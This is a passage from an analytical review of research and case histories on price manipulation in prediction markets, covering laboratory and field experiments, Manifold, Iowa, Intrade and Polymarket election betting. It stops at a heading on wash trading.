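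These managers made the opposite mistake from the forecasters who followed the price in Deck and colleagues' experiment. A warning that odds may be manipulated doesn't help readers much unless it gives some idea of how often and by how much. Choo and colleagues also describe work by Maciejovsky and Budescu in which some participants had an incentive to mislead the rest. Markets pooled information better than group discussions did, yet both participants and outside observers trusted the groups more.

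Some people may be better at judging when to doubt a price. In *Forecasting Skills in Experimental Markets*, more intelligent forecasters did better when prices were close to the true value, while more manipulative ones did better when prices were far from it.

### Markets that refund the losing side of a decision

A conditional decision market forecasts what would happen if somebody made a particular choice. Say a manager has to hire developer A or developer B, and opens a market for each on whether the project would finish on time. She hires the developer whose market has the higher price and cancels all trades in the other market, since nobody will find out whether the other developer would have finished on time.

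*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) uses an example to show how cancelled trades can make manipulation free. A manager will hire whichever of two developers, A or B, has the higher contract price, and will cancel all trades in the other's contracts. A's price is 60 cents and B's is 80 cents. An expert agrees with B's price but thinks A's should be 70 cents. Buying A's contracts earns the expert nothing if the manager hires B. So the expert buys A's contracts until their price reaches 70 cents and sells B's until their price falls below 70. The manager then hires A. The expert expects to profit on A's contracts and loses nothing on B's, but the company gets the developer the expert considers worse.

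To test whether people do this, the researchers recruited 398 online workers, who each traded alone against an automated market maker. Each worker saw two urns containing 32 or 68 black balls out of 100 and traded on the chance of drawing a black one. When a computerised decision maker drew only from the higher-priced urn, and workers could profit by misleading it, the combined pricing error for the two urns was about 6 points larger than when it drew from both. This was in addition to about 33 points of error unrelated to manipulation. Across all situations, the worse urn had the higher price 22% of the time, compared with 17% when there was no decision to influence.

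In theory, a decision maker can discourage manipulation by sometimes choosing the option with the lower price, so that the manipulator can't count on a refund. In the experiment, choosing partly at random did not reduce manipulation, and it led the decision maker to pick the worse urn 40% of the time.

Teschner and colleagues then put 186 other workers in pairs and found no additional error. They conclude that a second trader eliminates manipulation, but their data are too imprecise to show that. The estimated effect on the pricing error was −0.6 points with a standard error of 5, so the plausible range runs from about −10 to +9 and includes the effect they had found with single traders. A second trader can make manipulation riskier by reversing the price change, but only if there is time. The researchers mention the American Civics Exchange, which awarded prizes based on prices at a monthly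 deadline. Its traders learned to move prices at the last moment, and the exchange responded by closing at a random, unannounced time.

None of the workers cared which urn the decision maker chose, but real manipulators often would care about the decision. For example, people might bet on whether a politician would win an election if nominated, with all bets refunded if the party picks somebody else. A rival's supporters could push the price down to make the politician look unelectable, and they would get their money back if this convinced the party to pick somebody else.

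### Why the experiments disagree

The manipulator's budget is the most obvious difference between the experiments, but it can't fully explain their different results. Under the wealth-weighted formula from the previous section, a manipulator with a third of the money who bids as if the wrong outcome were certain would lower a justified price of 94 to about 63 and raise a justified price of 6 to about 37. Both prices would still be on the correct side of 50. Deck and colleagues' manipulators did more damage than that, in a market that was already inaccurate. Nobody has tested a range of budgets in otherwise identical laboratory markets, so it is unclear from these experiments how much money a manipulator needs.

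It probably matters more whether other traders know which way the manipulator is pushing. In the 2006 experiment, the bonus always rewarded high prices. Deck and colleagues' manipulators had to hide a colour that changed from round to round, and they used different tactics. In the last four rounds, two pushed the price away from the truth, one pushed it towards the truth and one held it flat. Choo and colleagues' traders sometimes knew that manipulators were present, but not which wrong policy they favoured, and this knowledge improved prices only a little.

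Seeing more of the market did not protect observers by itself. Most of Deck and colleagues' forecasters did badly even though they could see every open bid and offer, while Oprea and colleagues' observers saw only prices and were not measurably harmed. But the two experiments differed in so many ways, including the manipulator's pay, money and knowledge of the truth, that it is impossible to say which difference explains the results.

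### What a few minutes with students can't show

Rasooly and Rozzi object that laboratory traders are usually undergraduates working with artificial information, such as the number of balls in an urn, and that researchers can rarely run more than a handful of markets. Choo and colleagues ran 196 markets, but with only 14 separate groups of people.

The short rounds are a bigger problem for measuring how long a distortion lasts. In two to five minutes, as in the simulations, no new traders can arrive and nobody can do more research. If such responses normally take an hour, a laboratory market will look easier to manipulate than a real one. On the other hand, laboratory traders learn the true value within minutes and collect their winnings the same day. Someone who bets in June against an inflated price on a November election has to tie up money for five months, and may see the price rise further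 before it falls.

Laboratory traders also start with reliable clues, so, as in Smart and colleagues' simulation, a false report never fools them all at once.

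## Experiments that placed random bets in live markets

In live markets, newcomers can join and traders have weeks to respond, but measuring how far a purchase distorted the price is harder than in a laboratory. Suppose a contract on a court ruling rises from 50 to 55 cents after a large purchase and trades at 54 cents a week later. Other traders may have undone only a fifth of the distortion, or they may have undone all of it before a judge's sympathetic remark raised the price by four cents.

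Researchers can separate the effect of bets from the effect of news by placing bets in many markets and choosing the direction of each at random. Over enough markets, news affects those pushed up and those pushed down about equally, so any gap that remains between the two groups' average prices comes from the bets. Random bets also contain no information about the outcome, whereas a suspicious purchase in a case history may come from someone who knows something.

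### Cancelled bets at the racetrack

In an early field experiment, *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on horse races and then cancelled them at no cost. Tracks pool all the money bet on a race, take a cut and divide the rest among those who picked the winner, so a horse's odds depend on its share of the pool. If a horse has $2,000 of a $20,000 pool, another $500 raises its share from 10% to about 12%. Camerer compared each horse he had backed with a control horse that had started at similar odds.

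Camerer's bets visibly moved the odds. Cancelling them removed that direct effect, so any remaining difference between a horse he had bet on and its control had to come from other bettors. If they took a big bet as a sign of inside knowledge, they would bet on the horse too, leaving it with more money than its control after Camerer withdrew. The horses he bet on did attract slightly more, but the difference was small enough to be chance. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, the effect took about 20 minutes to vanish.

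Camerer's 1996 working paper, *Can Asset Markets be Manipulated?*, concluded that bettors had not mistaken the bets for information. The published version instead suggests that some bettors had and others hadn't, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out. Both explanations are consistent with an average reaction near zero.

Camerer's experiment provides little evidence of how well traders correct for someone else's bets, because he cancelled his own. Racetrack bettors also have little reason to follow an early bet. Winnings depend on the final odds, so an insider who bets early reveals the tip and may have to share the winnings with imitators. Insiders therefore have a reason to wait, and roughly half the money in Camerer's data arrived in the last three minutes before a race.

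### Fifteen bets on the 2000 election

Traders in election markets lock in their price when they buy, so an insider has no reason to wait. Rhode and Strumpf argue in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (2006) that even an early purchase can therefore look like an insider's. One of the two researchers tested this on the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 presidential campaign.

Iowa ran two markets on the race. One paid $1 if a party's candidate won the most votes nationwide, and the other paid according to the candidate's share of the vote. On 11 dates between July and early November, the experimenter traded in one market or both, placing 15 bets worth $3,116 in total. He used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to favour, except on one date in October, when he sold everything he held. He traded late in the evening, when few people were watching, to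 give the distortions the best chance of lasting.

The bets were large for such small markets. A typical bet in the winner market was $240, or 28% of an average day's trading, and in the vote-share market it was $120, nearly twice an average day's trading. Half an hour after a bet, the price had moved by an average of 2.5 cents in the winner market and 0.3 cents in the vote-share market.

Across all 11 dates, the bets raised the value of the favoured contracts by about 4% in the first half hour. Other traders undid half of that within two hours and all of it within twelve.

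Two markets covered the same vote, so if traders had taken a purchase in one as news about the election, the price in the other should have moved too. It rose by only about half a percent, which could easily be chance. When the experimenter placed bets in both markets at once, as someone with real news probably would, the effect on prices lasted about a day, though the estimate is imprecise.

The effects of bets placed in the second half of the campaign also took about a day to wear off, even though the market held more money by then. Two of the four double bets were in late October, so the experiment can't separate the effect of betting late from the effect of betting in both markets.

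Eleven dates are enough to show that a large part of the effect disappeared quickly, but too few to rule out a small lasting distortion. On an ordinary day, the highest and lowest prices in the winner market differed by 3.8 cents, more than the average bet had moved the price. Within days, these ordinary price movements would hide a remaining distortion of half a cent.

### 817 markets on Manifold

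Rasooly and Rozzi wanted enough markets to detect much smaller effects. They calculated that 849 would give them a 90% chance of detecting a three-point gap after a week, roughly the size they expected. They later discarded 32 markets that broke their selection rules, leaving 817.

The researchers used a random number generator to assign each market to one of three groups. In the first, they bought Yes shares until the Yes price had risen by five percentage points. In the second, they bought No shares until the Yes price had fallen by five points. They left the third alone. They placed the bets between December 2023 and April 2024, one per market, and recorded prices every hour for the next 30 days. The distortions were still so clear after 30 days that they decided to check the prices again at 60 days.

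| Time since the bet | Gap between the two pushed groups (points) | 95% range | Reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | | |
| 7 days | 7.5 | 6.6 to 8.4 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 5.1 to 8.6 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 2.9 to 8.2 | 44% |

The gap combines an upward and a downward distortion, so the average market was still off by about 3.7 points after a week and 2.8 points after two months. Upward pushes may have lasted better than downward ones. After a week, prices the researchers had raised were 4.4 points above the untouched group, while prices they had lowered were 3.1 points below it, but the difference between these two effects could be chance (p = 0.124).

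Most of the recovery came early, and the range for 60 days is wide enough that the gap may not have shrunk at all after the first month. By then, 46 of the markets had settled, and a settled market ends near 0% or 100% regardless of earlier bets. Without those 46, the gap was 5.9 points.

The sample included 103 markets on artificial intelligence and 50 on US politics, so a bet in one market might have affected related ones. To check, the researchers had a language model flag questions that seemed related and kept only one from each cluster. The gap after a week was still 7.5 points.

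Manifold's users bet with play money called mana, so they may have had too little reason to correct a wrong price. But during the experiment they could donate mana to charity at a rate of 100 mana to $1, and Manifold also ranked them by their earnings. Users did care about the money, since the number of donations to the most popular charity rose more than a hundredfold within a week when Manifold announced in April 2024 that it would cut the donation value by 90%.

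The trial record, *Experimental evidence on price manipulability* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2023), dates the last bets to 22 April, one day before that announcement. Part of the follow-up for the later bets therefore fell after the announcement, when there was less to gain from correcting a price. This might have slowed the recovery somewhat, but it can't explain why so much of the distortion from the winter bets remained after a week.

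### Which prices recovered faster

The researchers also compared markets with different features. The table gives the share of the distortion that traders undid within a week, and the probability of seeing a gap between markets at least as large as the one observed if the feature had no effect.

| Feature of the market | With the feature, or above the median | Without it, or below the median | p-value |
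|---|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |
| Any trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
| Number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |
| Total volume | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |

There is fairly weak evidence that Manifold markets recovered faster when they had a counterpart on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people submit probabilities instead of buying contracts. Only about 76 of the 817 markets had one. A trader who can look up a separate estimate has less need to learn from Manifold's price and can more easily see that it is wrong. If this explains the faster recovery, polls or the odds on another exchange should help too.

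Only one of the five differences is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but all five are in the direction Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicted. Before the experiment, they had also written that they expected active markets to be harder to manipulate. After collecting the data, they had to correct an error in the formula they had planned to use for these comparisons. A bigger problem is that they didn't assign these market features at random. Markets with many traders also tend to have more comments, more volume and more interesting questions, so the table can't show which of these features sped up the recovery.

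Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders (56 on average), other users undid only 37% of the distortion within a week.

### The same test with dollars

In September 2024, Manifold announced a second currency, Sweepcash, which users could exchange for about one dollar per unit, minus a 5% withdrawal fee. The Sweepcash markets ran on the same website with the same pricing formula, so they offered a direct test of whether play money had caused the slow recovery.

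Rasooly and Rozzi planned a second experiment with 110 of these markets. They dropped the group without bets because few markets were available. They also moved prices by four points instead of five, because their first results were already circulating and more five-point moves might have made traders suspicious. The bets cost $1,729 in total, an average of $15.72 each, and the most expensive cost $175.

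The gap between the two groups started at eight points and fell to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six. Traders had undone 27% of the distortion after one day and 42% after six. The mana traders had undone slightly less than 27% in a week. The sixth-day gap has a 95% range of 1.8 to 7.5 points, so traders could have undone much more or much less of the distortion than estimated. Manifold closed the Sweepcash markets in February 2025, before the researchers had a full week of prices for all of them. In the 89 markets with a full week of prices, the gap was 3.5 points on the seventh day.

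The difference may be due to trading activity rather than real money, because the Sweepcash markets were also more active than the average mana market. Among markets with a trade in the 24 hours before the bet, reversion was 51% with mana and 43% with Sweepcash. These estimates are too rough to show that reversion was equal in the two currencies, but they are no evidence that real money made traders better at correcting prices.

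### Why Iowa's prices recovered in hours

Differences in how often people traded probably explain much of the apparent contradiction between the Manifold and Iowa results. Manifold uses an automated market maker, so a price stays where the last trade left it until someone trades again. When Rasooly and Rozzi planned the Sweepcash experiment, they found that 104 of the 556 mana markets whose prices they had pushed had any trading in the previous 24 hours. In the other four fifths, a distortion could easily last for days because nobody traded.

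The model behind the experiment measures time in trades rather than days, so 60 days on Manifold is short. The mana markets that had settled by July 2024 averaged 136 trades in total. Iowa's presidential markets, by contrast, had about a thousand active traders, all betting on the same election.

Traders also stood to make very little money by correcting the mana prices. The experiment excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2, to move by five points. Under the formula for Manifold's market maker, a trader who was certain that a price near 50% had been right could expect to earn about 10 mana, or ten cents, by reversing a 200-mana push. The expected profit from reversing an average Sweepcash push was about 60 cents. In Iowa, $240 bought roughly 480 contracts at 50 cents each, and if that raised the price by 2.5 cents, reversing it was worth about $6. These sums are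 all too small to interest a professional, but a hobbyist might log in for $6.

Some Manifold users run programs that look for mispriced contracts and can trade on them even when the profit is only ten cents. These programs evidently left most of the distortions uncorrected. A program can't distinguish a random five-point move from a justified one without an independent estimate of the probability.

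Camerer's result is compatible with the others because he measured something different. He withdrew his money, so the odds could stay distorted only if other bettors had copied him. Rasooly and Rozzi left their bets in place, so their distortions would have lasted even if nobody had learned anything from them, as long as too few people traded in the other direction.

### Why a small push may outlast a large one

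A bigger purchase distorts the price more at first, but the reward for correcting the price grows faster than the distortion. With an automated market maker like Manifold's, doubling a push from five percentage points to ten roughly quadruples what other traders can expect to earn by reversing it.

A larger jump is also harder to believe. A five-point jump on an election contract could easily reflect a new poll or a rumour, and a trader who hasn't heard any news may assume that someone else has. A 30-point jump on a quiet afternoon makes traders look for news, and when they find none, they bet against the jump.

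Rasooly and Rozzi therefore expect the lasting effect to increase with the size of the push up to a point, then decrease. They haven't tested this, because every push within each experiment was the same size. In the Iowa experiment, the effects of bets placed in both markets seemed to last longer than those of bets placed in one, which suggests that the lasting effect depends on whether the bettor looks like an insider as well as on the size of the push.

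The researchers also think their results understate what a determined manipulator could do. They bet only once in each market, but a manipulator could buy again whenever the price fell, varying the amounts enough to look natural.

### How far the results carry

The Manifold experiments are strong evidence about small, quiet markets. When the bets were placed, the mana markets averaged 27 traders, while the Sweepcash markets averaged 14 traders and $176 in volume. At least one Sweepcash market had a single trader. By comparison, the median Polymarket or Kalshi market on risks such as wars and bank failures had a volume of $82,000 in Asterisk's data. The $2 limit in the main experiment also excluded the markets that were hardest to move.

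Prices might recover faster in larger markets, as they did in the busier markets on Manifold. When the same event trades on both Kalshi and Polymarket, someone who sees a price jump on one can buy the side that became cheaper there and the opposite side on the other, and profit without a view on the event. Such trades didn't protect Manifold's prices, because nobody could turn mana into dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi acknowledged before their experiment that this made manipulation much more feasible there.

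The researchers suspect, however, that distortions last longer in very large markets. Their data neither support nor refute this, because all of their markets were cheap to move. The busier ones recovered faster, but that is little evidence of what would happen in a market where the same price shift costs $100,000.

Recent papers differ on what to conclude from the field evidence. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) still cites Rhode and Strumpf for the view that documented attempts had only temporary effects. Smart and colleagues write that well-funded traders may keep prices wrong for meaningful periods. Both can be right about different markets, since distortions lasted hours in the Iowa market and months on Manifold. Readers interested in a particular contract would learn more from its recent trading than from either market's average.

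Nobody appears to have published a replication of the Manifold experiments, or a randomised test on Kalshi or Polymarket. Cost is one obstacle. In Ibrahim and Zaki's median contract, a five-point move took $21,773 of net trading. Moving 110 markets by that much would take roughly $2.4 million in purchases, although the researchers could expect to recover most of it when the contracts settled.

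## Large bettors and suspected manipulation in election markets

A few private bettors have staked millions of dollars on a single election. Researchers have never placed random bets that large. The private bettors' trades show what can happen in markets where an experiment would be too expensive, although their motives are uncertain.

### Party money on Wall Street

Before scientific polling, New York newspapers printed election betting odds almost daily from early October until the vote. In 1916, bettors in the city's organised markets wagered $158 million (in 2000 dollars), more than twice what the campaigns spent, according to Rhode and Strumpf. Party officials bet openly, often under their own names. Tammany Hall, the city's Democratic machine, reputedly kept a special fund for betting.

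Some of these bets expressed loyalty rather than belief. In 1900 the Tammany leader Richard Croker made well-publicised bets on the Democrat William Jennings Bryan, against his own preferences. Opponents often suspected attempts to manipulate the odds. In 1916, Democrats complained that money was flowing to Wall Street to lengthen the odds against President Wilson, because upstate farmers followed the odds and might be reluctant to back a loser.

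Rhode and Strumpf searched newspapers from 1880 to 1944 and found 46 accusations of this kind. Nineteen alleged deliberate manipulation. The other 27 alleged fake bets between confederates, or bluffs, in which someone offered a bet at unusual odds and withdrew it if anyone accepted. The fake bets and bluffs had little or no effect on the odds. In presidential races, the Democrat's price fell about 2 cents during alleged Republican manipulation and recovered the next day. During alleged Democratic manipulation, it rose about 12 cents over two days, then fell sharply. With races for governor and mayor included, the Democrat's price was still above its earlier range five days after alleged Democratic manipulation.

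These are averages over very few events, since only 11 of the manipulation charges concerned presidential races. The newspapers also made their accusations after seeing the odds move, so some of those moves may have been responses to real news, and some of the recoveries may have been unusual quotes followed by normal ones. Even if the estimates are right, a recovery within two days offers limited reassurance, because half of the charges came in about the last four days of the campaign, when two days was roughly half or more of the time left before the vote.

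### An appeal to party members in Berlin

Written evidence of a plan to move the odds is rare, but it exists for the 1999 state election in Berlin. The FDP, a small liberal party, needed 5% of the vote to enter the state parliament. An email to a mailing list for party members urged them to buy the FDP's contracts in an online election market. A subscriber forwarded the email to the team that ran one of the two markets on the race.

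It is unclear how much effect the email had. Data from both markets contain signs of manipulation. Trading in FDP contracts increased after the email went out, but so did trading in every other party's contracts, as one would expect near an election, so the increase doesn't show that members followed the advice.

German election markets usually limited how much each person could invest. A limit stops one rich bettor from setting the price, but it protects less against a few hundred party members who each buy a little. Their purchases would also look like broad support in the trading records, so investigators might never have suspected manipulation without the email.

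### A 44-point fall in three minutes

TradeSports, an exchange based in Dublin, ran the most influential market on the 2004 US presidential election, with more than $15 million in trading. Twice that autumn, a burst of selling knocked down the price of President Bush's re-election contract. Rhode and Strumpf obtained the record of every trade around both episodes, but not the traders' identities.

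| | 13 September | 15 October |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in Bush's price | 13 points in 14 minutes | 44 points in 3 minutes |
| Time after the selling until the effect was no longer detectable | about 45 minutes | about 3 minutes |
| Seller's result from buying back at once | gain of 4% at best | loss of more than 10% |

TradeSports confirmed that a single investor's large trades caused Bush's October fall from 54% to 10%, but this does not establish the investor's motive. The seller's haste is suspicious, because someone who merely thought Bush was overpriced at 54% had no reason to keep selling at 20%.

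Prices recovered much faster from the bigger fall. This fits Rasooly and Rozzi's suggestion that traders reverse implausibly large jumps more quickly, but two episodes are too few to test it.

The October attack required an investment of about $20,000, and *The Wall Street Journal* and *Time* both covered it. Rhode and Strumpf point out that a full-page advertisement in the *Journal* would have cost $200,000, so the attack could count as a success if the seller wanted publicity. That seems too generous, because the coverage publicised a press release in which TradeSports blamed one investor, and a reader who learns that somebody attacked the market has little reason to conclude that Bush was losing.

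Rhode and Strumpf also see a trend towards faster recovery, from days in the old New York markets to hours in their Iowa experiment and minutes on TradeSports. The comparison is shaky because their New York prices are daily at best, so a recovery within an hour would not show up, and because the attempts to move prices differed greatly in size. In 2012, a trader on Intrade, TradeSports' successor, kept a price out of line for considerably longer.

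### The bettor who backed Romney

In *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) analysed every trade in Intrade's market on the 2012 presidential election. The data covered 6,300 accounts, identified only by number. One account bet only on the Republican, Mitt Romney, by buying contracts on him and selling contracts on President Obama. It built up a stake of $6.9 million and lost all of it. In the last two weeks of the campaign, it supplied a third of all the money on Romney.

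The account used large standing orders, unlike the sudden selling of 2004. On the afternoon of Election Day, Intrade's order book held bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28% to 30%, and offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70% and 71%. Obama's price could not rise above 71% until traders had bought all the contracts offered at those prices. As results came in, his price climbed on Betfair, a larger exchange based in Britain, but barely moved on Intrade despite heavy trading.

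Between 7:30 and 9 in the evening, the trader spent more than $375,000 to hold the price. Then he stopped, and Obama's price on Intrade shot up to the Betfair level. About an hour later he returned to support Romney at a much lower price, and the two exchanges diverged again. This is unusually good evidence that one person's orders caused a distortion, because it shows the price with and without his orders on the same evening. Someone looking for sudden jumps as a sign of manipulation would have missed it, because the suspicious sign was a steady price.

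Obama's contract had traded 5 to 10 points lower on Intrade than on Betfair for months. Rothschild and Sethi think the trader may have distorted the price modestly for several days and more heavily in the final hours, but they can't tell from their data how much of the months-long gap he caused.

Comparing Intrade with Betfair made the distortion easy to see, but other traders could not easily correct it. In principle, they could have profited from the gap by buying Obama on Intrade and betting against him on Betfair, but they had to deposit enough money on both exchanges to cover the worst case on each, and to deal in two currencies. On election night, clearing the wall of offers would have taken more than $100,000, and nobody could transfer new money to Intrade at short notice.

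The trader lost more than he should have expected to lose. Suppose he paid an average of 30 cents for each dollar of possible winnings, and the contracts were really worth 23 cents, roughly what the gap with Betfair implies. His expected loss on $6.9 million was then about $1.6 million. That is a lot to spend on a hobby, but little compared with the more than $2.6 billion that the campaigns and their allies spent on that presidential race.

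### Three explanations for the same trades

Steady buying on one side is not suspicious in itself. On Intrade, 87% of traders never changed direction. Another account bet $2.1 million, almost always on Obama, and made a profit of $867,000. Its record is nearly the opposite of the Romney bettor's, but it has not attracted comparable suspicion.

The Romney bettor may simply have believed that Romney would win, and Rothschild and Sethi can't rule this out. The main objection is that Romney's contract was consistently cheaper on Betfair, so someone who expected him to win should have bought it there. But Americans found Betfair costly and difficult to use.

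He could also have been hedging, which means making a bet that pays off when another investment loses money. In earlier elections, US shares had tended to rise on good news for the Republican, so someone who had bet on a fall in the stock market might have bought Romney contracts as a hedge. Rothschild and Sethi checked whether this would have worked in 2012. During the first debate, which went badly for Obama, his price fell from 71% to about 66%, but share prices slipped instead of rising as they had tended to in the past. On election night, they rose modestly as Obama won. Romney contracts would have been useless or worse as a hedge against a move in the whole market, though they could still have hedged a bet on particular companies.

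The remaining explanation is that the trader wanted to make Romney look stronger, to help with fundraising, morale or turnout. Rothschild and Sethi consider this likely. Leaving huge standing orders open while votes are being counted is a poor way to make money, because anyone with fresher news can trade against them. The trader also withdrew just as voting ended in Colorado, which they describe as the last swing state to close its polls. His return an hour later is harder to explain this way. By then he could influence little of the turnout, and a trader who still believed in Romney's chances and thought his contracts were now underpriced would also have returned.

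If he had a political aim, it probably failed. People posted screenshots of the lopsided order book that afternoon, and anyone could compare Intrade's odds with Betfair's.

### The bettor who backed Trump

In October 2024, several large accounts on Polymarket bet heavily on Donald Trump to win. Polymarket said a French national was behind them. DL News' *How one trader's $26m Trump bet exposed Polymarket's prediction problem* puts the total at $26 million, Smart and colleagues put it at $45 million, and the most detailed study of the market uses about $30 million. Trump's price rose from roughly 50% after his debate with Kamala Harris on 10 September to about 60% by 21 October.

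That study, by Tsang and Yang (2026), in *The Anatomy of Polymarket*, reconstructs the market from its public blockchain records. For each 30-day period, they estimated how strongly Trump's price responded to an hour's net buying, with this relationship:

change in ln(p/(1 − p)) = λ × net buying in millions of dollars

Price impact, measured by λ, peaked at 0.518, when $1 million of net buying was associated with a rise of about 13 points from a starting price of 50%. By October, λ had fallen to about 0.01, and the same amount of buying was associated with a rise of a quarter of a point. Tsang and Yang conclude that the market had become deep enough to absorb the large bets without an extreme change in price.

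But the trader spent far more than $1 million, and spending thirty times that much can move the price a good deal even in a market where $1 million hardly matters. Tsang and Yang put λ at between 0.01 and 0.04 around the time the large accounts appeared. If the formula held for $30 million of net buying, the lower value would raise the price from 50% to 57%, which is most of the increase that occurred, and the higher value would raise it to 77%. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the trader's effect, because the formula describes what happens within an hour, while his opponents had weeks to respond, and because news that makes many people buy at once also inflates λ.

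Analysts at the time disagreed about how easily the market could be manipulated. The Block's *Polymarket claims no evidence of market manipulation in US election bets* reports that analysts at Presto thought $65 million in daily turnover made manipulation impractical, while the data firm Kaiko took the modest open interest of $267 million as a sign that the market was highly illiquid. Neither number measures how many offers were waiting near the current price. Turnover was also easy to overstate. A later version of Tsang and Yang's paper found that adding up the blockchain records gives $958 million for the Trump market in October, compared with $391 million when each exchange is counted once. This correction does not account for any wash trading.

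### Did other exchanges confirm the price?

Defenders of Polymarket pointed out that odds were similar on other exchanges. Strobel (2024), who worked for a developer of Bitcoin apps, noted that Trump's odds were 59.9% on Polymarket, 58% on Kalshi and 56% on PredictIt, which limits each trader's stake. In 2012, by contrast, Intrade's odds had been far from Betfair's.

Agreement between exchanges is weaker evidence against manipulation if some of them follow the others. *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) measured how much each of nine betting platforms contributed to changes in their common price during the 2024 campaign. Polymarket and Betfair together accounted for nearly 85%. A distortion on Polymarket could therefore have spread to smaller platforms, whose prices would then have seemed to confirm it. Betfair is a better check because it also led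 the others, though its traders could see Polymarket's odds.

PredictIt is a useful comparison because its $850 betting limit prevented a rich bettor from pushing its price directly. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that Trump's chance of winning averaged 53% on PredictIt over the final month, compared with 57% to 60% on exchanges without such limits and 50% to 51% in forecasting models based on polls. The gap of 4 to 7 points between PredictIt and the other exchanges is about what one would expect if wealthy Trump supporters had raised the price where no limit stopped them.

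The study's preferred explanation is that PredictIt's limit keeps heavy traders whose bets do not follow their politics from correcting the partisanship of casual bettors. It finds that such traders account for most of the volume on Kalshi. Trump's victory made the higher prices look more accurate, but a single result can't show whether 53% or 60% was the right probability.

### What the French trader wanted

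In *The Anatomy of a Blockchain Prediction Market*, the revised version of their study, Tsang and Yang (2026) interpret October's trading as a clash of beliefs rather than one-sided manipulation, mainly because money flowed into both candidates' contracts at once. Net daily purchases of Trump contracts rose from around $0.1 million at the end of September to almost $5 million on 3 October, and a lot of money also went into Harris contracts. The correlation between the two flows rose from about 0.17 to 0.76.

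This pattern doesn't show whether the trader bet because he expected Trump to win or because he wanted to manipulate the odds. In Hanson and Oprea's theory, a manipulator also attracts money to the other side. The first version of Tsang and Yang's paper describes the money for Harris as partly a response to the large Trump bets. They also calculated the correlation over the preceding 90 days, so a sudden jump probably reflects a few extreme days. Their data provide evidence of how the market responded to the trader, but little evidence of his reasons.

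Better evidence comes from outside the trading record. The trader told *The Wall Street Journal* that he had no political agenda and wanted to make money. He had commissioned private polls that asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote, which he thought would reveal support for Trump that ordinary polls missed. People don't usually pay for research if they only want to create a false impression. He also said he had used extra accounts to hide his buying from traders who would otherwise raise their prices. An honest bettor has good reason to do that, but so does a manipulator who wants his bets to look like they came from many people.

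Polymarket said it had found no evidence of manipulation. The company stood to benefit from that conclusion, but nothing in the public record contradicts it. The French trader appears to have been a confident gambler who had done some research.

The outcome of each election probably affects how people see the two men. The one who won is remembered as shrewd, and the other, who lost $6.9 million, as a likely manipulator. But when the odds were close to even, winning is poor evidence that a bettor was sincere, because a manipulator who bought the same contracts would have won the same amount.

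### A few accounts hold most of the money

The French trader was an extreme case, but large bettors dominate most prediction markets. On Intrade in 2012, the top 1% of traders accounted for 67% of volume. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026), which covers more than 3.1 million Polymarket accounts, attributes 79.2% of financial participation to the top 1%. The real concentration could be higher because one person can control several accounts.

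In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues studied 588 million trades across all of Polymarket's markets. Among users who made money, the top 1% took 76.5% of the gains. Winners tended to post offers and wait for others to accept them, while losers tended to accept whatever price was available.

These figures show that a price can depend on the views of very few people, but they don't show that those people want to mislead anyone. Trading style is also weak evidence of intent. For nearly three quarters of his volume, the Romney bettor posted offers and waited for others to accept them, like the winning traders in Akey and colleagues' study, but he lost more than anyone else on Intrade.

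Among the Polymarket accounts with the largest election purchases, those that bet only on Trump and those that bet only on Harris split the rest of their money among other subjects in fairly similar ways. The two groups differed more among accounts with small election stakes. This would make sense if most large bettors were general gamblers and not partisans, who would presumably care mostly about politics. But according to the study, an election purchase does not establish a buyer's political affiliation or motive.

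### Candidates, regulators and the 2026 midterms

No court or regulator found that any of these bettors had traded to mislead the public. Proving manipulation under US law generally requires showing that the trader meant to create an artificial price or acted deceptively. That is hard to establish even with a record of every trade, as with the Romney bettor.

Exchanges can avoid having to prove a bettor's intent by banning certain people from a market. One of the two Kalshi cases in the CFTC's February 2026 advisory concerned a candidate for governor of California who bet about $200 on his own race and posted a video of it. Kalshi fined him and suspended him for five years. It did not have to show that he wanted to change the odds, because its rules forbade the bet whatever the reason. The violation was proven, but $200 is too little to distort a busy market, and a candidate's friends or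 donors can make the same bet with less risk of discovery.

Abrams traced one trader's bets on the Nebraska and Michigan Senate races in the November 2026 midterms. The trader held them until Election Day, which is evidence against a plan to sell at a profit when favourable polls came out. Holding is weaker evidence of whether a bettor wants to influence the odds, because a partisan who hopes to make a candidate look strong also has reason to hold. The Romney bettor kept the vast majority of his contracts to the end. Nothing in Abrams' findings suggests that the midterm trader wanted to influence the odds, but holding the bets does not rule it out.

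### Which attempts come to light

Rothschild and Sethi write that attempts to manipulate prediction markets had historically been futile, citing Rhode and Strumpf. That conclusion is based on attempts that somebody noticed. The 2004 seller attracted attention by moving a price 44 points in three minutes. The FDP's appeal became known because a subscriber who received it passed it on. Observers spotted the Romney bettor because Betfair offered nearly identical contracts at a different price, and researchers could examine his account only because they obtained Intrade's private records.

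A more careful manipulator might buy for weeks through several accounts and raise a price by 3 points. If no other market offered the same bet, nobody would know what the price should have been, and the purchases would look like growing confidence. Such an attempt would be more likely to succeed and less likely to appear in a newspaper or study, so the historical record probably overstates how often manipulation fails. The record may also include honest bettors who drew suspicion because they were wealthy and bet wrong, so it is no better a guide to how often people attempt manipulation.

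Researchers can also look for patterns across many elections instead of relying on accusations. In the old New York markets, Rhode and Strumpf found that candidates priced slightly above 50% lost more often than candidates priced slightly below it. They suggest that parties may have spent most heavily when their candidate was just behind, to make him the favourite. But the difference is small enough to be due to chance, and it does not appear in the races for mayor, where Tammany Hall should have had the most influence.

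## Wash trading: how common it is and how it is detected
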